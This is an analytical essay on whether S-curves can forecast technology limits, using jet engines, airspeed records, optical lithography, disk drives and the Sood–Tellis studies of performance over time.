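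Whittle and his backers formed Power Jets in 1936 with £2,000. Its first engine was designed to compress air to about four times its original pressure in a single stage, though Whittle knew of no single-stage compressor that had exceeded two and a half times. He assumed the compressor would be 80% efficient, while most engineers expected 65% at best. The engine ran under its own power at the first attempt, on 12 April 1937, but immediately accelerated out of control. By August it had reached 13,600 revolutions per minute, short of its design speed of 17,750. Combustion was poor, and the compressor performed far below expectations. The theory had been right about the propeller for a decade, but it did not show when a gas turbine would be good enough to replace it.

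### Jets against piston fighters

The first British jet aircraft flew in May 1941 and reached an indicated speed of 240 mph, about half the 1939 piston record. By 1944 the German Messerschmitt Me 262 could fly at about 540 mph, roughly 90 mph faster than the best piston fighters in service. Even the crossover in speed depended on the jet, however, because Britain's first operational model, the Gloster Meteor, reached only about 415 mph that year and was slower than several piston fighters.

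Jets burned more fuel than piston engines for the same thrust. Whittle's first design called for 0.3635 pounds of fuel a second to produce 1,240 pounds of thrust, or about 1.06 pounds an hour per pound of thrust. If a good piston engine burned half a pound per horsepower per hour and its propeller turned 80% of that power into thrust, it would need about 0.33 pounds an hour per pound of thrust at 200 mph and about 0.67 at 400 mph. The two engines would burn fuel at the same rate at roughly 630 mph, but no propeller could have stayed 80% efficient at that speed. The comparison probably understates the jet's fuel use, since Whittle's figure is a target for a stationary engine that had not yet run.

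Early jet engines also wore out quickly. Russell's *Making Jet Engines in World War II*, a review of the historian Hermione Giffard's 2016 book of that name, gives 150 hours between overhauls for the British Welland engine and 25 for the German Jumo 004. Piston engines in fighters usually lasted a few hundred hours. The German figure reflects wartime shortages as much as jet technology, because Junkers had to redesign the engine to use very little nickel, cobalt or molybdenum and made its hot parts from coated mild steel.

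| Measure | Piston engines | Early jets | When jets took the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 469 mph (record, 1939) | 240 mph (1941), about 540 mph (Me 262) | By 1944 |
| Fuel per hour for each pound of thrust, at 400 mph | About 0.67 lb | At least 1.06 lb | Not at speeds that suited propellers |
| Time between overhauls | A few hundred hours | 25 hours (Jumo 004), 150 hours (Welland) | After the war |
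| Labour to build one engine in Germany | 3,000 hours, later 1,250 for some BMW engines | 700 hours (Jumo 004) | From the start of mass production |

Airlines could not accept short range and frequent overhauls in return for speed, as fighter pilots could. Jets replaced piston airliners on main routes only in the 1960s, when they carried 100 to 170 passengers at about 575 mph. Frenken and Leydesdorff note that propellers survived on short routes, driven by gas turbines instead of piston engines. The propeller and the piston engine, which had seemed to be one technology, had different limits and successors.

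### The airspeed record

The airspeed record is a popular illustration of successive S-curves. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog post about forecasting, reads it as three or four generations of engine, each of which improved until it reached its limits and gave way to the next. These are some of the main steps, with two faster craft that fall outside the official record:

| Date | Aircraft | Engine | Speed (mph) |
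|---|---|---|---|
| December 1920 | Nieuport-Delage 29V | Piston | 194 |
| October 1934 | Macchi M.C.72 seaplane | Piston | 441 |
| April 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Piston | 469 |
| November 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Turbojet | 606 |
| August 1955 | North American F-100C | Turbojet | 822 |
| March 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Turbojet | 1,132 |
| May 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | Turbojet | 2,070 |
| July 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | Turbojet | 2,193 |
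| *October 1967* | *North American X-15* | *Rocket* | *4,519* |
| *November 2004* | *NASA X-43A, uncrewed* | *Scramjet* | *6,755* |

An analyst in 1939 could have found either a plateau or an acceleration in the speed of piston aircraft, depending on whether seaplanes counted. The overall speed record rose by almost 18 mph a year from 1920 to 1934, when a racing seaplane set it, then by about 6 mph a year until 1939. Among aircraft with wheels, the record rose from 354 mph in 1935 to 469 mph in 1939, a much faster rate than before.

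Later flights fit the predicted limit better. In 2017 a modified wartime fighter reached 532 mph, only 13% faster than the 1939 record. After the war, private racing teams did most of the work on faster piston aircraft, with far less money than air forces had spent, so physical limits don't fully explain the slowdown. But the fastest propeller airliner, the Tupolev Tu-114, had very powerful gas turbines, and its record was still only 545 mph.

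The turbojet years fit the pattern less neatly. The Fairey Delta 2 beat the previous record by 38% within seven months, although both record-setting aircraft had turbojets. Much of the difference came from the shape of the aircraft, so engine generations alone cannot explain the curve. The official record also has a gap from 1939 to 1945, when nobody ratified records and a German rocket plane secretly flew at 624 mph.

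The SR-71's speed record has stood for fifty years. Astral Codex Ten attributes this to the limit of ramjets, which compress air by forward speed alone, and to a lack of economic and regulatory will to build anything better. The first explanation is wrong, because ramjets have flown much faster than the SR-71. The Lockheed X-7, an uncrewed ramjet test vehicle, flew at more than four times the speed of sound in the 1950s. The X-43A, powered by a ramjet that burns fuel in a supersonic airflow, later flew about three times as fast as the SR-71.

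The apparent ceiling depends on what counts as an aircraft. It is 2,193 mph for crewed, air-breathing aircraft that take off under their own power, but more than twice that for the X-15, which carried its own oxygen and was launched from under a bomber's wing. Lack of demand is a better explanation for the plateau. Concorde carried passengers at about twice the speed of sound but left service in 2003 without a successor, and today's airliners fly at about the same speed as those of the 1960s.

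### Germany's reasons for building jets

The war brought jets into service sooner, but Britain and Germany built them for different reasons. Russell reports Giffard's argument that Germany turned to jet production because it had failed to develop faster piston aircraft. Its jet engines were cheap substitutes that factories could make while materials were scarce, using brutally exploited labour. Britain and the United States had better piston engines and more resources, so they developed jets with the postwar years in mind. Key.Aero's *Wartime German jet engines were made on a vast scale* reports that Germany had built more than 6,500 jet engines by the end of the war, nine times as many as Britain.

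On Giffard's account, Whittle and von Ohain began work on the jet engine because they presumed the piston engine would fail, but Germany mass-produced jets because of an actual failure. The inventors' early start supports Foster's view that the search for a successor can begin while the old technology is still improving. Germany's mass production is closer to Dosi's view, since metal shortages and military priorities determined when the jet came into wide use. Meher-Homji thinks official opposition had already delayed Whittle by years, so a forecaster in 1930 would have had to predict both that delay and the war.

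Even Whittle foresaw the limits of the old technology better than the potential of the new one. In a later textbook, *Gas turbine aero thermodynamics with special reference to aircraft propulsion*, he recalled predicting that jet engines would run for about 500 hours between overhauls, but they eventually ran for thousands. His notebooks from 1936 included calculations for engines at 1,500 mph, yet he doubted that long-range supersonic aircraft would ever be possible.

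Constant derived his concept from the turbojet, so the turbojet cannot also test it. Finding out how often successors begin this way would require statistical studies of many innovations, not one success. Foresight was also unusually easy in this case, because the speed of sound does not depend on engine design and engineers knew it accurately long before aircraft came near it. IBM had a less reliable limit to work from. It worked on a superconducting computer from 1964 to 1983, partly because physicists expected semiconductors to reach a plateau, but De Liso and colleagues show that this plateau did not occur.

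## Optical lithography: a limit that was repeatedly predicted and passed

IBM also invested more than a billion dollars in printing chips with X-rays, because experts expected ordinary light to become too coarse for the job. As with the superconducting computer, the expected limit moved. Experts first made that forecast with confidence in 1977, but for decades the industry went on printing its finest circuits with ultraviolet light from lamps and lasers.

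Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, studied why the forecasts kept failing. She collected the development costs of every commercial lithography machine from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people in the industry. Optical lithography is therefore one of the few cases with figures for research effort as well as time.

### Printing a circuit with light

Manufacturers make chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon. They coat each wafer with resist, a chemical that changes where light falls on it, and project the circuit pattern onto it from a template called a mask. They then strip away the exposed resist, use the remaining pattern to add or remove material, and repeat the process for each layer of the chip. Smaller circuits run faster and cooler, so the main measure of a printing machine, or aligner, is the smallest feature it can print. That was 10 to 15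 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) in the late 1960s and well under one micron by 1994. Over the same period, the price of an aligner rose from a few thousand dollars to two or three million.

Light spreads as it passes through a lens, which blurs the image. The smallest feature that an aligner can focus follows from a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

resolution = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

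The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and is larger for larger lenses. The factor k1 covers most other influences, chiefly the resist, the mask and how well the factory controls the process. A smaller result means finer features.

In the late 1970s aligners used light of 436 nanometres (thousandths of a micron), with an aperture of 0.167 and a k1 of about 1. Dividing 436 by 0.167 gives about 2,610 nanometres, or 2.6 microns. Experts thought that light shorter than about 240 nanometres would be hard to use. At that wavelength the formula gives 1.44 microns, which they took as the limit of optical lithography. (Henderson calls this light the "i-line", but the industry uses that name for light of 365 nanometres, which would have put the limit at about 2.2 microns. Her argument works with either figure.)

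A larger lens looked useless because of the depth of focus, the distance above and below the wafer's surface within which the image stays sharp:

depth of focus = k2 × wavelength / numerical aperture²

Here k2 is about 0.5. Doubling the aperture halves the smallest feature but cuts the depth of focus to a quarter, leaving much less room for error. In the early 1980s manufacturers wanted a depth of focus about three times the resolution. Dividing the second formula by the first gives a ratio of k2 / (k1 × numerical aperture), which was then 0.5 / numerical aperture at any wavelength. Keeping the ratio at three limited the aperture to about 0.167. The leading aligners focused light with mirrors, and engineers could not easily raise the aperture of these systems above 0.167 either, so the limit seemed to have two independent causes.

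### What the forecast had assumed

Aligners with glass lenses instead of mirrors appeared in 1978, and by 1980 it was clear that customers would accept them. Nikon and Canon, two Japanese companies with long experience in optics, then built lenses with apertures that experts had thought impossible a few years before. These lenses lowered the limit to about 0.9 microns, even with the old 436-nanometre light.

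Chipmakers had once wanted a larger margin of error, but they put more and more work into managing depth of focus, and by the early 1990s the leading ones could work with a depth about equal to the resolution. That allowed an aperture of 0.5 and, with light of 240 nanometres, features of 0.48 microns. Better resists and process control meanwhile lowered k1 to about 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories. With the laboratory figure, the limit fell to 0.24 microns.

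The Rayleigh criterion was as true in 1994 as in 1977. The experts' predictions were wrong because they applied it with numbers based on the lenses, factories and chemicals of their own time.

Henderson plotted successive predictions of the limit against the performance that aligners achieved. The predicted limit fell repeatedly as the machines improved, and optical lithography outlasted each forecast. By 1994 experts put the limit at about 0.2 microns, which at the industry's rate of progress implied that optical lithography would stay at the leading edge for another three or four years.

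Companies had been investing since before 1970 in two expected successors, X-ray lithography and electron-beam lithography, which draws the pattern with a beam of electrons. At least one company was using electron beams in limited production by 1977, and in 1982 a trade magazine called X-ray lithography "Optical's Heir". The first X-ray aligners were meant to print features of 1 to 1.5 microns, about the smallest that optical lithography was expected to reach. By 1994, X-ray aligners would have needed to print features of about 0.1 microns to displace optical lithography. IBM moved research money early, as Foster advised, but it had misjudged the limit of optical lithography.

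### From 0.2 microns to extreme ultraviolet light

Chipmakers passed the 0.2-micron limit too. By the 1990s the industry was setting out its expectations in shared roadmaps, which Adner and Kapoor (2016) used in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* to trace how the predicted limit changed. The 1991 roadmap put the smallest features that 248-nanometre light could print at 250 nanometres, or 0.25 microns. The 1997 edition lowered this to 150 nanometres and the 1999 edition to 130, which chipmakers reached in 2001.

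The limits were revised because the next generation of machines was delayed. Those machines used light of 193 nanometres and needed a resist that nobody had yet perfected. Chipmakers could not wait, so the industry moved research money back to the older machines. The limit of the old technology therefore depended partly on how late its successor was, and no analysis of the old technology alone could have revealed this.

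The industry planned to move from light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres to 157, but it could not solve the problems with masks and lens materials at a commercial scale. Engineers instead kept the 193-nanometre light and put water between the lens and the wafer, a method called immersion. The numerical aperture equals n × sin θ, where θ is half the angle of the cone of light and n is the refractive index of whatever lies between lens and wafer. A sine cannot exceed 1 and air has an index of about 1, so the aperture in air is limited to about 1. Water has an index of about 1.44 at 193 nanometres. In *The amazing longevity of Moore's Law*, Goossens gives 1.35 as the highest aperture that immersion machines reached and reports a k1 below 0.30 for the most demanding layers.

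With those figures the formula gives about 43 nanometres, some 33 times finer than the limit experts expected in the late 1970s. The larger aperture contributed a factor of 8.1 to this improvement and the lower k1 a factor of 3.3. Shortening the wavelength from 240 to 193 nanometres contributed a factor of only 1.2, although the experts had thought shorter wavelengths were the only practical route to finer features.

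A single exposure cannot print a regular pattern of lines with a k1 below 0.25, whatever the lens or resist. At a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35, this limits the lines to a width of about 36 nanometres. Chipmakers made smaller features by multiple patterning, printing some of the lines in one exposure and the lines between them in another. According to Works in Progress' *How ASML took over the world*, they could make 22-nanometre features this way by 2010. Each additional exposure takes machine time and has to line up with the previous one, so going below the single-exposure limit raised the cost per layer.

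The first products with chips made by extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light of a much shorter wavelength, went on sale in 2019. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) follows the idea back to American work in 1981 on forming images with soft X-rays for microscopes and telescopes. Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, applied the idea to chips. When he presented his first images in 1986, the audience doubted he had made them. Bell Laboratories proposed similar work to the American government that year, but the reviewers were extremely negative and thought silicon chips would never need features as small as 0.1 microns.

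In 1993 the researchers changed the name from soft X-ray to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, partly to escape the reputation of the X-ray machines that IBM and NTT were still struggling with. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Lasers produce it by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin a second, and because air and glass absorb it, mirrors must direct it through a vacuum. The Dutch company ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, shipped its first production models in 2013. The experts of the late 1970s had correctly expected a much shorter wavelength to take over, but they expected it before 1990, about 30 years too early.

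This table applies the formula to each stage, taking a k1 of 0.3 for EUV as an illustration:

| Stage | Wavelength (nm) | Numerical aperture | k1 | Resolution (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice in the late 1970s | 436 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 2,610 |
| Limit expected in the late 1970s | 240 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1,440 |
| With a larger lens | 240 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 480 |
| With the best laboratory k1 of the early 1990s | 240 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 240 |
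| Immersion | 193 | 1.35 | 0.3 | 43 |
| Standard EUV | 13.5 | 0.33 | 0.3 | 12 |
| High NA EUV | 13.5 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 7 |

The most advanced chips of 2025 were labelled "three nanometres", but such labels were marketing names and no longer described the size of any feature.

The last row of the table covers a new generation of EUV machines with a larger aperture, which entered volume production in 2026. According to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026), Intel prints certain layers of some laptop processors with them and gets as many working chips as with standard EUV. *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon* (Cutress, 2026) puts the price at $380 million a machine. By September, four customers were operating ten of them, and Huang (2026) judged in *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker* that adoption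 now depends less on the optics than on whether chipmakers can justify the cost.

Mask size is also a constraint. With today's six-inch masks, a High NA machine covers only half the usual area in one exposure, so designers must fit the chip into the smaller area or stitch two exposures together. Intel and ASML are promoting masks twice as long, and TechSpot's *ASML targets 2033 for High-NA EUV with larger masks* (2026) reports an expected productivity gain of 40%.

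Experts are also discussing a new limit, which is whether EUV will be the last wavelength. Hutcheson (2026), in *Are there no more wavelengths?*, reports that people raised this question at the 50th anniversary of the field's main conference. Wavelengths shorter than 13.5 nanometres raise serious technical problems, and the machines would be extremely expensive to develop. Hutcheson was sceptical of the idea before the conference but came away less certain.

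### Why the curve fitted afterwards

Henderson also plotted the smallest printable feature against years and against person-years of research. Both plots look like textbook S-curves, but she points out that they would have supported the wrong conclusion. If X-rays had replaced light when expected, historians could have attributed the end of optical lithography to the Rayleigh criterion and called it predictable. An S-curve can therefore fit past progress well without showing in advance where the limit is.

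Henderson argues that a technology's ceiling depends on its parts, on what its users need and can manage, and on the complementary technologies they use with it. For an aligner, the parts include lenses, and the complements include resists and masks, which other companies often develop for their own reasons. Engineers who spend years making small improvements to one design stop noticing their assumptions about everything around it, so they mistake current performance for an absolute limit. She adds that such a belief can be self-fulfilling if companies stop funding the old technology. In this industry, enough companies kept improving lenses and resists to prove the belief wrong.

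Complements can also hold back a successor. Adner and Kapoor studied ten new generations of lithography between 1972 and 2009, each of which could print finer features than the leading technology when it went on sale. They measured the years from each new generation's first sale until it outsold the old one. They rated the difficulty of developing its masks and resists by counting articles about problems with them in a trade journal, and interviewed 32 experts as a check. They also calculated how much the old technology's resolution improved through better lenses and a lower k1 after the new generation appeared.

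New lithography technologies replaced old ones in an average of three years when they needed few new complements, such as masks and resists, and the old technology had little room to improve. The move from 436- to 365-nanometre light needed little change to existing masks and resists, but it took seven years because the old machines kept improving. The move to 248 nanometres took 11 years because the old machines were improving and the new ones also needed a new kind of resist. X-rays, electron beams and 157-nanometre light never took over.

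These results fit the theory closely, but they come from ten cases in one industry. The study also measures the old technology's potential by how much it later improved, which nobody could have known when the new technology went on sale. It therefore explains the delays better than it could have predicted them.

Optical lithography is also a clearer example of the sailing-ship effect than the sailing ship itself. Nikon sold the first 365-nanometre machine in 1985. Canon responded by putting its research into larger lenses for 436-nanometre light, and the older machines improved quickly for the next six years. This was a deliberate response to a new rival, as the strict definition of the effect requires. The later improvement of 248-nanometre machines was different because the industry was making up for a successor that had failed to arrive. Rapid late improvement in an old technology can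 therefore mean either that its successor is a serious threat or that the successor is having problems.

### Limits that held

Adner and Kapoor's evidence also weakens Henderson's case in some respects. She treated optical lithography as one technology, but they divided it into eight generations, several of which did reach a limit. Mirror-based aligners never got far beyond an aperture of 0.167, and the first machines with glass lenses overtook them within a few years. By 2005, when immersion machines went on sale, 193-nanometre machines without water had little room left to improve. On this view, the experts of the late 1970s were right about the machines they knew but wrong to apply the same limit to every machine that used light. Whether a technology has passed its limit or been replaced by a successor can depend on how broadly the analyst defines it.

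Adner and Kapoor also attribute the failure of X-ray lithography largely to its own problems. Semiconductor Digest's *Technology interdependence and the evolution of semiconductor lithography* describes the worst of these, which involved the mask. An X-ray mask had to be the same size as the finished pattern, while glass-lens machines could use a mask five or ten times larger and shrink its image. The usual mask materials did not work with X-rays, and the substitutes were not rigid enough. X-ray lithography might therefore have failed even if optical lithography had been unable to go below 1.44 microns.

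Forecasters elsewhere in computing have missed a real limit. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, recalls that an industry consensus once expected processors to run at 10 gigahertz (ten billion cycles a second) by the 45-nanometre generation, but they reached only 3 to 4 gigahertz. Engineers had kept the power used by each square millimetre of chip constant as transistors shrank, a pattern called Dennard scaling. This broke down in the early 2000s because supply voltages could not keep falling. One reason was that the insulating layer inside each transistor was already only a few atoms thick. Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor in 2004 because it would have been too hard to cool. Chipmakers added more processing cores instead, so computers kept improving after clock speeds stalled.

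Markov distinguishes loose limits from tight ones. The limits set by fundamental physics are unavoidable but usually too distant to matter. Two calculations based on such limits would allow Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to continue for 150 or 600 years. Engineering limits are much closer, but engineers often find ways around them. Markov's examples include the diffraction of light, which engineers overcame in part by using computers to distort the mask so that the blurred image comes out in the right shape. Foster's method needs a limit that is both close and unavoidable, and Markov finds that such limits are rare. Constant's example worked so well because the speed of sound was such a limit for propellers.

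## Disk drives, lamps and displays: tests of the S-curve across firms and technologies

Lithography experts mostly agreed on their technology's limit, and they were wrong. Makers of computer disk drives disagreed about one of their technology's limits, so Clayton Christensen, a management researcher at Harvard, could compare firms that had acted on different forecasts. He published the results in 1992 in a pair of papers, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve*. The marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis later collected performance records for dozens of technologies and checked whether they followed S-curves.

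### Ferrite heads and thin-film heads

A disk drive stores data as small magnetised spots on a spinning disk. A head just above the surface writes and reads them, and a smaller, more precise head can fit more spots into each square inch. In the 1970s manufacturers ground their heads from ferrite, a magnetic ceramic. Some engineers expected grinding to reach its limit soon and worked on thin-film heads, which manufacturers build up in layers with the photographic methods used to make chips.

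Burroughs introduced thin-film heads in 1976 and IBM in 1979. Other established firms thought ferrite heads could still improve, and refined them to recording densities well beyond those at which the early switchers had abandoned them. In his first paper, on components, Christensen found that progress with each type of head followed an S-curve, but that the curve flattened at different levels in different firms. A physical limit on ferrite would have stopped every firm at about the same density, so the early plateaus must have had some other cause. Christensen suggested that a forecast of slow progress can cause the slowdown as well as result from it. If managers decide that a technology is mature, they move their engineers elsewhere, and it stops improving in that firm.

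Henderson had warned that the same belief could be self-fulfilling in lithography, but it did not come true there. The disk-drive evidence also fits the view of Gans and colleagues that a firm's choices determine which of a wide range of possible curves it follows. But it doesn't show how much of the difference between firms came from choices rather than skill, since a firm with weaker ferrite engineers would have had good reason to switch early.

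Thin-film heads eventually replaced ferrite heads, but Christensen found that firms that switched early gained no strategic advantage over those that extended the old technology. New companies were at a particular disadvantage. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), he reported that more than 60 firms entered the industry between 1981 and 1986. Only four of them tried to compete with thin-film heads in their first products, and all four failed. Established firms led on both the ferrite and thin-film curves, whereas Foster had expected attackers to win by starting on the next curve.

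### Smaller drives for new customers

Attackers did much better when the layout of the whole drive changed. In 1990, Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark had distinguished component innovation, which replaces a part with a better one, from architectural innovation, which changes how the parts fit together but leaves the parts themselves much the same. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Technology & Strategy* gives two of their examples. Xerox pioneered plain-paper copiers, but in the 1970s competitors introduced much smaller and more reliable machines that needed little new science. Xerox took about eight years to launch a competitive product and lost half its market share. RCA developed a prototype portable radio in the mid-1950s, but Sony used technology licensed from RCA to enter the American market with portable radios, and RCA could not match Sony.

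In disk drives, the architectural changes were reductions in the diameter of the disk, from 14 inches to 8, then to 5.25 and 3.5. Each smaller drive was at first worse by the standards of existing customers. According to *The Innovator's Dilemma*, a typical 8-inch drive of 1981 held 60 megabytes at about $50 per megabyte, while a 5.25-inch drive held 10 megabytes at about $200 per megabyte and took five times as long to find data. Makers of minicomputers, the main buyers of 8-inch drives, had no use for the 5.25-inch drive. But it weighed 6 pounds instead of 21, took up about a quarter of the space and cost $2,000 instead of $3,000. Makers of desktop computers needed a small, cheap drive, and 10 megabytes was enough for them.

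Sales to these new customers paid for further work on the small drives. The drives' capacity grew faster than minicomputer buyers' needs and eventually met them. The small drives took over this market while the larger drives could still hold more, so there was no crossover in capacity. Steamships had similarly started with passengers and mail, but bulk shippers switched on each route only after steam became cheaper than sail there.

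Christensen's second paper therefore proposed replacing the usual chart of two S-curves, for this kind of change, with a separate chart for each market, each with its own measure of performance. The new architecture first improves along an S-curve in its own market, then enters the old market when it becomes good enough for it. Finding that first market is more a commercial problem than a technical one, and established firms were bad at it. Two-thirds of the 14-inch manufacturers never introduced an 8-inch drive.

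In his 1997 book, Christensen expanded this into a general theory of disruptive innovation, in which inferior products from new firms repeatedly displace industry leaders. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* notes that the original research mainly covered disk drives in the 1970s and 1980s, and that the few published quantitative tests have not confirmed the theory. Christensen and co-authors (2018) complained that people still widely misunderstood its core concepts. The dispute matters for S-curves because the disk drive industry, which changed its architecture every few years, may be a poor guide to other industries.

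### Fourteen technologies in four markets

Sood and Tellis published their first test in 2005 as *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation*. In the standard account, a new technology's performance follows an S-shaped path that starts below that of the old technology, crosses it once and ends above it. Sood and Tellis thought this account relied on scattered cases and circular definitions. If an analyst calls a technology "radical" because it overtook its predecessor, the claim that radical technologies overtake their predecessors is true by definition.

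They defined a technology by the scientific principle behind it, regardless of its later success. By this definition, a light bulb that heats a wire and a lamp that passes current through a gas are different technologies, but a better filament or a fluorescent tube folded into a compact shape is not a new technology. For each market, they then chose the main measure of performance on which products competed and recorded the best product on sale each year.

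The study covered 14 technologies in four markets: computer storage (bytes per square inch), monitors (pixels per square inch), printers (dots per square inch) and data transfer (megabits per second). The performance of most technologies stayed flat for long periods and then jumped, rather than following a single S-curve. The paths of rival technologies sometimes crossed more than once and sometimes never did.

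A new technology can overtake an old one and then fall behind again, as happened with monitors. Liquid-crystal displays (LCDs) passed cathode-ray tubes in resolution in 1996. Sony kept investing in tubes and brought out a flat-screen version, and tubes regained the lead for a few years before losing it for good in 2001. Samsung, which had backed LCDs, became the largest maker of LCD monitors. An analyst who saw tubes recover in the late 1990s could reasonably have concluded that LCDs would lose.

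### Successors that start below the old technology

*Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis 2010, a working paper published in final form in 2011) extended the records to 36 technologies in seven markets, adding lamps, recorded music and painkillers. It included every technology sold in each market, which avoids choosing only the famous successes. The data cover 1,942 technology-years, each of which is one technology followed for one year.

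Electric lamps followed some of the most complicated paths, measured by light output per watt. Arc-discharge lamps, on sale from 1908, and gas-discharge lamps, from 1932, were both more efficient than existing lamps at launch. Gas discharge then stagnated and lost its lead to arc discharge, which improved every few years. After almost 20 years, a large improvement put gas discharge ahead again. Meanwhile, incandescent bulbs were less efficient than both but continued to outsell them for decades, so efficiency was evidently not most buyers' main concern, at least at the prices they paid for electricity.

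Across all seven markets, 17 of the 36 new technologies (47%) started below the best existing one on the main measure, and only six of those 17 ever overtook it. Histories of successful successors leave out technologies like the other 11, which started behind and stayed there. The remaining 19 were already ahead when they went on sale, unlike Whittle's jets or the first 5.25-inch drives.

Established firms introduced inferior new technologies about as often as new firms did. Only 12% of these technologies were cheaper than the dominant one, although a low price made a new technology more likely to take over. Price, like performance, depends on the measure used. The small disk drive of 1981 was cheaper per drive but four times as expensive per megabyte.

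Sood and Tellis also asked when a company selling the new technology overtook the market leader. They used a hazard model, which estimates the chance of an event in each year if it has not happened yet. Starting below the old technology lowered that chance, which they present as evidence against Christensen. Their percentages imply a less clear result, because five of the 17 technologies that started below the old one led to a change of leader (29%), compared with three of the 19 that started above it (16%). This is the opposite of what the model found. The model may be right, since it allows for price, firm size and other factors, but eight events are very few for estimating so many effects.

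The paper's test of prediction has a similar weakness. For each technology, the researchers fitted the model to the other 35 and predicted if and when it would overtake another. The average error ranged from 0.6 to 6.1 years, depending on the kind of event and how recent the information was. These are good results for events that may come decades after a technology appears. However, the researchers set the warning threshold to balance false alarms against missed events, probably using the same data. That would make the forecasts look more accurate than they would be on new cases.

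Technologies often survived after newer ones overtook them. Dot-matrix printers, for example, found a niche alongside laser and inkjet printers. Chandrasekaran, Tellis and James (2021), in *Ensuring Market Entry or Survival During Disruptive Technology Innovation*, add that some customers use both the old technology and the new one, so a firm does not have to choose between them immediately. If a paradigm ends when people stop using it, many of these technologies lasted for decades after they were overtaken.

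### The Step and Wait model

If performance really moves in jumps, a forecaster should predict jumps. Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, built a model to do this and called it Step And Wait. One part predicts the size of a technology's next improvement and another predicts how long it will take to arrive. In its simplest form, after n past steps the expected size of the next one is:

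M × (b + sum of past steps) / (M × n + a − 1)

The model measures steps on a logarithmic scale and estimates the constants M, a and b from all the technologies together. For a technology with no history, n is zero and the formula gives M × b / (a − 1), the typical first step across technologies. As n grows, the formula approaches the average of the technology's own past steps. The model calculates waiting times the same way. A fuller version adjusts both step sizes and waiting times for the technology's year of introduction, the number of rivals and a few other variables. The model does not require progress to slow near a ceiling.

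These are some of the model's estimates, converted from logarithms. The last column comes from an ordinary exponential curve fitted to the same records:

| Technology | Introduced | Typical step | Typical wait (years) | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incandescent lamps | 1879 | × 1.12 | 19.7 | 2% |
| Gas-discharge lamps | 1932 | × 1.31 | 14.0 | 2% |
| LED lamps | 1965 | × 1.40 | 3.6 | 14% |
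| Cathode-ray monitors | 1929 | × 1.46 | 3.6 | 21% |
| LCD monitors | 1967 | × 1.65 | 3.3 | 23% |
| Magnetic storage | 1937 | × 1.42 | 1.3 | 36% |
| Optical storage | 1982 | × 3.60 | 10.8 | 13% |
| Inkjet printers | 1975 | × 2.48 | 2.2 | 38% |
| Fibre optics | 1977 | × 8.94 | 1.9 | 55% |

Moore's law, in its 18-month doubling version, implies growth of 59% a year. Among the 25 technologies in the study, wireless data transfer exceeded that rate and fibre optics came close, but the rest were slower. Magnetic storage took 28 months to double, compared with the 13 months predicted by Kryder's law, a similar rule for disk drives. These results are a fair criticism of applying Moore's law to everything, but they provide little evidence about the original law, which concerned the number of transistors on a chip.

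When more technologies competed, improvements were smaller and further apart, perhaps because the rivals shared a limited supply of money and researchers. This counts against the sailing-ship effect, which predicts that competition will speed up an old technology's improvement. But the finding is an average, so individual cases such as Sony's tubes or Canon's lenses may still fit the effect.

Sood and colleagues tested the Step And Wait model on 804 technology-years of data. They hid the last five years of each record, 2005 to 2009, and predicted them with Step And Wait and eight other methods. In its simple form, Step And Wait had a median error of a factor of about 1.22, compared with 1.31 for the logistic curve and 1.57 for the exponential curve. With the extra variables, the error fell to 1.14 for Step And Wait and 1.35 for the exponential curve, but rose to 1.36 for the logistic curve.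 Step And Wait gave the best forecast, or tied for it, on 10 of the 25 technologies.

A flat forecast, which predicts no change for five years, had a median error of about 1.27. This was better than every smooth curve without extra variables and only slightly worse than Step And Wait. But these technologies often go more than five years without improving. Incandescent lamps typically go nearly 20, so a five-year flat forecast for them will usually be very accurate. The test therefore shows that S-curves are poor at short-range forecasts of the best product on sale, but it can't show whether progress eventually reaches a limit.

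It also failed to predict one of the largest changes in the sample. LED lamps improved so fast after 2004 that every model tested with the extra variables was wrong by an average factor of more than three, and Step And Wait by a factor of four. The lighting records in the earlier study end in 2000, when LEDs had not yet overtaken their rivals. They have since replaced incandescent and fluorescent lamps for most purposes. Some of the 11 technologies that had started below their rivals and never overtaken them may also have needed more time.

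### How the records shape the curves

Part of the staircase comes from the researchers' practice of recording the best product on sale, which improves only when somebody launches a better one. Suppose that engineers steadily double a technology's performance every two years, but firms launch a new product only every four years. The record will then be flat for four years and jump fourfold, although research never paused. Laboratories can also be far ahead of the products on sale. Scientific American's *Kryder's Law* recounts that Mark Kryder's research centre set out in 1990 to demonstrate four billion bits per square inch, when disks held around 100 million, and met the goal in four years. A record of commercial products would not include that advance until someone sold such a disk.

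The 2012 study's treatment of missing years probably also exaggerates the plateaus. If two records several years apart showed the same performance, the researchers filled in the years between as flat. If performance had risen, they left those years out because they could not tell when it rose. Only about 11% of the technology-years were missing, so this treatment probably did not create the plateaus.

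Starting each record at the first commercial sale also omits much of the slow early stretch of Foster's curve, which comes before there is anything to sell. Whittle's engine, for example, first ran four years before a British jet flew. Without these early years, an S-curve loses its lower bend, and a successor is more likely to seem superior from the start.

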